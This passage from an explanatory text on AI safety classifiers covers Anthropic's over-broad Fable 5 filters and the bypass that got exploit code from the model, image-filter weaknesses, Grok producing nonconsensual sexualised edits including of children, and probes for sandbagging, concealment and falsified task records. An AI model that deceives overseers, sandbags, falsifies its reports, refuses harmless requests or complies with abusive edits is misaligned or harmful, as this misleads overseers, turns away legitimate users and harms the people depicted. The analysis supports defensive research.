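On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. It gave the same model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders under the name Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user is told. This fallback is less disruptive for the user than a refusal, which makes a low threshold for flagging requests easier to justify.

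Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably benign. The company calls these requests a safety margin and made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block everything prohibited or high-risk, and as a margin they also block a large share of low-risk requests. In biology, the company blocked almost all requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

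According to Anthropic, the margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches content the company had blocked as a precaution, while the most dangerous content stays blocked.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or software flaws.

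An unreviewed outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how much the rate of blocking could vary between subjects. The tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
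| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test covered only one configuration, in June, and with 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. But the pattern fits Anthropic's account of blocking almost all biology. If that was the policy, the classifier applied it correctly to the giraffe question, and any mistake was in the policy.

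Complaints began within a day. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Many critics were angrier about another safeguard, which weakened Fable's answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, then apologised and made it visible. Users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so hidden intervention makes over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) harder to correct.

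The blogger thezvi defended the wide margin in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable with weaker safeguards, so without the wide margin users would realistically have been using Opus all the time rather than falling back to it 5 per cent of the time. That is a good argument for someone who mostly writes software, but not for a biology teacher, who was getting Opus nearly all the time anyway.

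### The bypass and the export controls

In the days after the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

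The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a security threat. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

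The government was concerned about what the model could do without its safeguards. Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong protection. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Officials saw less danger in other companies' models because none was as capable. They also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

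There were reasons to take the worry seriously. One report of a bypass doesn't show how much the technique could extract, and officials had little time to find out. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

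Anthropic replied that the bypass had given nobody anything new, which would mean it had reached only the safety margin. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and said that a standard strict enough to recall Fable over it would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

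Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the response to it was disproportionate. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic had shared it with her.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced with more effort, which was the government's worry. However, officials published nothing to show that the technique could reach capabilities unique to Mythos. The wide safety margin probably made the disagreement worse. When a company blocks a lot of harmless material, more of the ways past its safeguards will lead to something harmless, and an outsider who finds one can still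 truthfully report that the safeguards failed. The severity scale that Anthropic later drafted with other companies is meant to separate such cases from dangerous ones.

### What the retrained classifiers changed

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable was back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* cites a letter from the Commerce Secretary, according to which the company had also agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity.

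Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and a miss rate just under 1 per cent would still give an attacker a fair chance of success over 100 independent attempts. Anthropic says that answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, even though, by Anthropic's account, the gap it closed had exposed only routine defensive work. The announcement gives no figure for this increase, so readers can't tell how many programmers were inconvenienced.

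By contrast, on 7 August the company announced a revised classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

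An 85 per cent drop in fallbacks doesn't by itself show that the classifier became more accurate, since raising the threshold would also reduce them. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Given how much obviously harmless biology the first version blocked, a large improvement with little loss of safety is plausible.

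Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

### When defenders and attackers send the same text

Better training could have taught Fable's classifier to allow the giraffe question, but it can't remove the errors that come from dual use. Suppose 1,000 people send identical requests to find flaws in a piece of software, and 990 of them maintain the software while 10 want to break into it. The classifier gives all 1,000 requests the same score, as with the nurse and the poisoner. The filter can either allow them all and help 10 attackers, or block them all and turn away 990 defenders. The lowest possible error rate is 1 per cent, however good the classifier is, and achieving it means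 helping every attacker.

Legitimate and dangerous research also overlap in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. To make a live vaccine, researchers have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The rest of the conversation may not show whether a request is legitimate, because a skilled attacker can describe a legitimate project too.

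Under its cybersecurity policy, Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing it to find many of the rest. This is difficult to enforce because the wording of a request to check some code doesn't reveal which kind of vulnerability the code contains. Which vulnerabilities should be blocked also changes as other models improve.

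Anthropic says that what matters for high-risk dual-use requests is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A developer has to check this outside the conversation, for example by verifying an employer or a professional licence. Anthropic plans to keep blocking such requests on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Meanwhile, it offers Mythos 5 to selected security organisations and runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. In the example of the 1,000 requests, verification could let most of the 990 maintainers through without helping the ten attackers.

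Identity checks also produce false positives, such as excluding a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them, and misses, such as admitting a thief who uses a vetted person's account. People may also disagree about whom to trust. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 for access to an earlier Mythos model. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that US officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports identified as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

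## Filters for images and image generators

Image generators turn written prompts into pictures, and many can also edit photographs that users upload. Most start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. Developers can check the prompt before this process starts or the picture when it ends. Checking the prompt takes little computation, but it can't take account of what the generator will draw. *InGuard* (2026) points out that a check on the finished picture comes only after all the computation is done. It also mentions FlowGuard, a newer method that inspects half-formed pictures and stops generating unsafe ones early.

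### Matching known images

Perceptual hashing finds copies of images already identified as harmful. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, but similar-looking pictures have similar perceptual hashes. In a simple version, the program shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high, then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. That makes eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 bits (ones and zeros). A platform compares this code with a list of codes for known images and reports a match if, say, at most 10 bits differ.

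Saving a picture at lower quality might change two or three bits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 on average. If the bits were as random as coin tosses, unrelated pictures would differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. But a platform with a list of a million codes makes a million comparisons for every upload, so about 1 per cent of harmless uploads would match one of them. Platforms therefore need longer codes or a stricter limit.

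A match is strong evidence, because a person has usually looked at the same picture before. But a newly generated image isn't on any list, and accepting looser matches doesn't help, because the code records a pattern of light and dark, not what the picture shows. Hashing therefore can't stop a generator from producing the first copy, though it can stop further copies once someone reports the image and adds its code to a list. That helps against the spread of such images. In September, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told platforms they had only weeks left to address that spread (Ofcom, 2026).

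### Comparing an image with stored concepts

The original safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator from 2022, could judge new images. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the checker's procedure from its code. It computed the embedding x of the finished picture and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or phrase, using cosine similarity:

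cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only their directions matter. For x = (3, 4), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, when c = (4, 3), and 0 when c = (4, −3). The checker blacked out a picture if its similarity to any stored concept exceeded that concept's threshold. Three further embeddings represented children, and if a picture came close to one of these, the checker lowered the other thresholds.

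The developers published the embeddings but withheld the words behind them, saying they wanted to limit people's exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not screen for violence. It did not screen for violence against children either, because the embeddings for children only made it stricter about sexual content. In an informal test, it also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. A company that added Stable Diffusion to its own product could not have learned any of this from the documentation.

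### Trained classifiers and UnsafeBench

A developer can instead train a classifier on labelled pictures. NudeNet learned to recognise nudity from about 160,000 pictures. The NSFW ("not safe for work") detector from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, adds a small trained layer to CLIP. Q16, also based on CLIP, learned to separate "morally negative" pictures from positive ones. *InGuard* notes that these tools have different target labels, so a developer who wants to catch gore must test for gore specifically.

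In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared eight classifiers on real and AI-generated images. They searched a collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones for 11 categories of content from an OpenAI policy, including hate, violence and self-harm. Three of the researchers labelled the results and discarded unusable images, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. The three agreed only moderately (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the classifiers' errors are probably disputable.

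The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-4V and LLaVA are vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

| Classifier and category | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker, sexual content | 0.833 | 0.727 |
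| LAION's NSFW detector, sexual content | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet, sexual content | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, sexual content | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16, violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| LLaVA, all categories | 0.426 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4V, all categories | 0.712 | 0.707 |

NudeNet, Q16 and LAION's detector were trained on real pictures and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, did better on generated pictures than on real ones. So classifiers do worse on kinds of pictures they weren't trained on, and generated pictures aren't necessarily harder to classify. Many of the misses were painted or drawn scenes, or grids of small pictures. To test whether these features caused the misses, the researchers took 17 real pictures that the classifiers had judged correctly and made 153 painted or grid versions of them. Accuracy generally fell as the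 painted style became stronger or the grid finer.

F1 can hide the difference that matters most to a developer, which is whether a classifier misses harmful images or flags harmless ones. On hateful images, Q16 scored 0.533 and GPT-4V 0.423, yet Q16 missed 30.6 per cent of them and GPT-4V only 14.4 per cent. GPT-4V scored lower because it flagged 42.5 per cent of the harmless images, against 16.6 per cent for Q16. Neither could be used to block images automatically. About 40 per cent of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe, but on a service where one image in a thousand is hateful, the same error rates would make only about 0.4 per cent of Q16's flags correct.

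Qu and colleagues also made pixel changes too small for people to notice. Random changes had almost no effect on the five conventional classifiers, but the strongest method of tailoring changes to each classifier made them get almost every picture wrong. The proofs against small changes mentioned in the first section are called certified robustness.

More recent evaluations suggest that the choice of classifier still matters a great deal. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the labels from three tools with labels agreed by two people for 400 generated images. The old Stable Diffusion checker matched the human labels on 59.0 per cent of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5 per cent, and the Moderation API service on 89.2 per cent. The checker's narrow coverage probably explains part of its low score. Even the best tool's labels differed from the human labels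 on about 43 images, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many of those were unsafe images that the tool missed.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open generators, some with built-in safety mechanisms and some that users had modified to avoid restrictions. The researchers turned news captions into unsafe prompts, and people judged 1,500 of the resulting pictures. Prompts for gore produced harmful content 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for sexual content and 43.6 per cent for stereotypes. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, since the prompts were deliberately unsafe. The high figure for gore would be expected if developers had concentrated on nudity, as they did in 2022.

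### Models that read a written policy

Vision-language guards check pictures against a written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does with text. LlavaGuard returns a verdict, a category and an explanation. Google's ShieldGemma 2 estimates the probability of a violation. *SafeVision* (2025) lets a developer add a new category of harm by describing it in the prompt. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) cites newer systems, including GuardReasoner-Omni, which covers text, images, video and audio.

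These models have the same weakness as text classifiers that learn labels without learning the policy. A guard trained on thousands of nude pictures labelled "unsafe" may keep blocking them even when an art museum's policy allows them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents SafeGuard-VL, which is meant to avoid this problem by learning to understand unsafe content before learning to apply policies to it. It did better than earlier guards when the policy changed, but the researchers tested it on a benchmark they had built themselves. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) provides another benchmark for how well guards adapt to policy changes.

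Cost used to be a serious objection. In 2024 Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V to classify 1,000 pictures. They then trained the much smaller LLaVA on their own data. It averaged 0.836 on five outside datasets, compared with 0.830 for GPT-4V. So a specialised open model could match a large commercial one, at least on the few types of harm those datasets covered.

### Changing the generator itself

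All these filters leave the generator able to draw prohibited content, whereas concept erasure alters the generator so that it no longer does. Typically, developers retrain the model on prompts containing an unwanted concept, such as nudity, to draw what it would have drawn without that concept. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) changes the text encoder, the part that converts the prompt into numbers for the generator, so that prompts for explicit content produce safe pictures that keep the rest of the prompt's meaning. The quality of ordinary pictures fell only slightly. Combining the new encoder with other protective methods generally helped, but on one set of test prompts it didn't help a version of one method that steers the generator strongly, so adding a safeguard doesn't always make a generator safer.

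Changing the encoder doesn't change the part of the model that generates images, and researchers have recovered supposedly erased concepts from several altered generators. Harmful images can also combine concepts that developers have good reason to keep, such as swimwear and children, which remain after nudity is erased.

The success of erasure is also hard to measure. Researchers commonly use Q16 and NudeNet, both trained on real pictures, to count the unsafe pictures that remain. If erasure turned photographic nudity into painted nudity, NudeNet might count fewer unsafe pictures even though the nudity remained. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect generators, stresses that its own "unsafe" rates come from automated classifiers, one of which is the old Stable Diffusion checker. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive material from the training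 data would probably prevent more harm than any output filter.

### What the pixels leave out

A harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together. Take a portrait of a family from an ethnic minority captioned "Meet our new neighbours", and a photograph of rubbish bags captioned "Time to take this out". Both pairings are innocent, but swapping the captions makes both hateful. If a filter scores the picture and the caption separately and adds the scores, the two hateful pairings have the same combined total as the two innocent ones, because they contain the same pictures and captions. No threshold can therefore flag both hateful pairings and pass both innocent ones.

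A filter therefore has to evaluate the picture and text together, and even then it may do badly. In the household-robot test described earlier, adding camera images made two guardrails miss dangerous instructions more often.

Sometimes the picture and text don't contain the information needed to decide whether to block an image. People of 17 and 19 can look alike, and an invented person has no date of birth, so a classifier can only estimate apparent age. To identify someone, a filter needs a reference photograph, which it won't have for most private individuals. It also can't determine consent from the file, because the same file may be a picture that a woman published herself or one that a former partner stole. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told PBS that people can become targets without having an account, because others can post their pictures.

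An image editor has more information than a filter that checks only the finished picture, because it also has the uploaded photograph and the instruction to change it. A developer who can't verify consent can still prohibit a whole type of edit, such as undressing anyone who appears to be a real person.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Around the end of 2025, many users tagged that account under photographs of other people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". According to PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026), Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, says people had already been making sexually explicit deepfakes with the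 account since that summer.

The scale is uncertain. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", a category that may include much lawful material. Orain (2026), a news site, reports more than three million sexualised images in eleven days, 23,000 of them of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes the figure of 23,000 to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material. Not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition, and anyone counting them has to judge age by appearance, but even a tenth of that figure would be about 200 images a day over the eleven days.

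X at first held users responsible, threatening to suspend people who prompted Grok for illegal images but announcing no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). It then limited image generation to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The duties under investigation include updating a risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026).

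On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked the generation of new images of real people in such clothing, but only where those images were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

The next day, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports that the editing block wasn't working yet. In a more systematic test that month, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to alter them. They told it that the people shown had not consented or were particularly vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases in the first round, according to Android Headlines. Rival chatbots, including ChatGPT and Llama, declined such requests.

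In a statement on 14 October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence but not yet decided whether X had broken the law. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could access some pornography on X, and X had corrected this. Ofcom could not investigate how images were created in the separate Grok app because of a gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. The company, now called SpaceXAI, had nevertheless restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in the app in January. It later blocked people in the UK from using the app's image tool to make or view pornography. The statement gives no figures for how often these restrictions fail.

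### Detection or policy

Until mid-January, Grok's failure was mainly a policy failure. "Put her in a bikini" is easy to interpret, and a filter can refuse it without identifying the woman or her age. Reuters' requests were even easier to interpret because they stated that the person had not consented, and other companies' systems refused them.

xAI's written rules for Grok did prohibit help with child sexual abuse material. But Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reports that they applied this to requests that "clearly intend" such use, told Grok to "assume good intent", and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. Those words are indeed ambiguous. By the cost rule in the previous section, though, a developer who considers a sexualised image of a child 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal should refuse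 at a probability of 0.01 per cent. A rule that resolves doubt in the user's favour amounts to a far higher threshold.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". Her article is an opinion piece, and some of its evidence is allegations in lawsuits, but the Post's reporting and Grok's own rules support her conclusion.

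By 14 January X had announced a rule against such edits, so the failures after that date need a different explanation. Grok's filter may have failed to recognise the requests, or X may not have applied the rule everywhere. X's explanation to the regulator might help show which, but Ofcom refused a freedom-of-information request about it, citing a legal exemption.

### Testing filters for child sexual abuse material

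To measure how often a filter misses child sexual abuse material, a developer would normally run it on labelled examples, but possessing or making such images is a crime in most countries. UK law also covers AI-generated ones, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. Red-teaming a generator has the same legal problem, because a successful attempt creates an illegal image. UnsafeBench contains no such material, so a good score in its sexual category is not direct evidence that a filter catches child abuse images. Labelling can also distress the people who do it. Qu and colleagues labelled all their pictures themselves to avoid exposing others, even though the set contained no illegal images.

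Evaluators can avoid creating an image by testing whether the system refuses a prompt while image generation is switched off. This measures the prompt filter but not the image filter. An organisation with legal authority to hold the material can also run the filter for them and return only the counts. The Reuters reporters used photographs of themselves, all consenting adults. Their test showed that Grok ignored statements about consent, but it couldn't show how Grok judged age.

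Another approach is to test the components separately, using lawful pictures of adults for a nudity detector and ordinary pictures of children for an age estimator. If the first catches 95 per cent of nudity, the second recognises 90 per cent of children, and their errors are independent, a filter that requires both would catch about 86 per cent of images showing both. But neither detector has been trained or tested on the combination, and UnsafeBench shows how much accuracy can fall on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test models directly, which would let them measure performance instead of estimating it this way.

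## Detecting harmful use from a model's internal activity

The filters described so far judge text and pictures that a person could also examine. A probe, such as the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, is a small classifier that scores the model's activations instead. A language model processes its input in many layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token. If harmful requests tend to produce different activations from harmless ones, the probe can learn the difference.

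### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe for our toxin filter, the developer collects requests that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Call the list of activations for one token h. The probe has a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, and a single number, b, that shifts every score up or down. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results together with b, and converts the total into a probability:

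p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a tiny model has three activations per token, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.8, −0.4) and b = −1. The total is 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.4, so the probability is about 60 per cent.

A training program adjusts the weights, w and b, to make the average penalty for wrong predictions as small as it can, without changing the model itself. The usual penalty is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. If the prediction is 60 per cent, the penalty is 0.51 for a harmful example and 0.92 for a harmless one.

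A request contains many tokens, each with its own score. The developer must combine these scores, for example by taking the average or the highest, and then apply a threshold as with any other classifier.

A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. With 5,000 activations per token, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a separate language model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs roughly 5 billion. But only someone with access to the activations can use a probe, which excludes most customers of commercial models. A new model also needs a new probe.

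An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The model may represent a request as dangerous without this affecting its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The probe may also detect something other than harm, such as quantities in grams if most harmful requests in the training data mention them.

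Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested probes for deception on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, in scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to. Probes that read the last token of the prompt distinguished honest from deceptive answers with 53 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, while probes that read the answer reached 93 per cent. Luikham also added patterns of activations to make the model more or less deceptive. In this model, the patterns that worked best came from the end of the prompt, where probes had detected deception poorly.

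### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products. The probes in the study read only the user's input, not the model's answer.

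The main difficulty was the length of some inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several large collections of code. Training a probe on inputs that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones.

Averaging the token scores works badly when a short harmful request is surrounded by a lot of harmless code. Suppose harmful tokens score 6 and harmless ones −4, before the sigmoid. If 10 of 20 tokens are harmful, the average is 1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent. If 10 of 10,000 are harmful, the average is −3.99, which gives 2 per cent. Taking the highest score instead solves this problem, but long inputs then have more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000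 tokens has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance.

Both problems appear in the results. An attention probe, in this table, learns which tokens should count most in its average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
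| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The researchers selected the fourth design, which computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. On long prompts, it did almost as well as a probe trained on long prompts. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found another that worked about as well.

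To compare the classifiers overall, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error rate in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates and harmful requests are rare, a single missed attack still counts for far more than a single false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the example of the service with 10 million exchanges a day, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

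The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 6.18 per cent for the averaging linear probe and 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. The researchers then used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. When they sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. One combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

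The weighted average hides some weaknesses. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several messages, and 42 per cent of harmful requests that another model had disguised. Flash missed 14 per cent and 21 per cent of these, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes for deception

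Developers also want to know when a model is deceiving them, perhaps by hiding something it did during a task or by deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Its answer may look honest, but its activations could provide evidence of deception that is missing from the text.

In 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained a linear probe to detect deception using simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model processes the same statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Its training data leaves out the activations for the statement's last five tokens so that it can't simply learn to recognise false statements.

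Apollo's probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed, even though it was trained on neither. But it sometimes flagged honest answers, and later research found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten sets of examples.

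Like other classifiers, a probe can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports both figures for probes that look for deception by agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the task records that contained falsification. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 per cent.

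Even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate is high for an agent that takes many turns. If errors on different turns are independent, a harmless task of 20 turns has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Gemini had carried out the tasks, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the records. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal activity, so it must have detected signs of falsification in the records themselves.

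### Lies that the probes were not built for

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by openly released models, classifies them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. It showed that detectors often work on one kind of lie but fail on another, especially when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several new probes on four parts of the collection, using the model Mistral Small 3.1.

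The table gives AUROCs for probes that read activations at two layers. The last column is for probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| Lie | Linear probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
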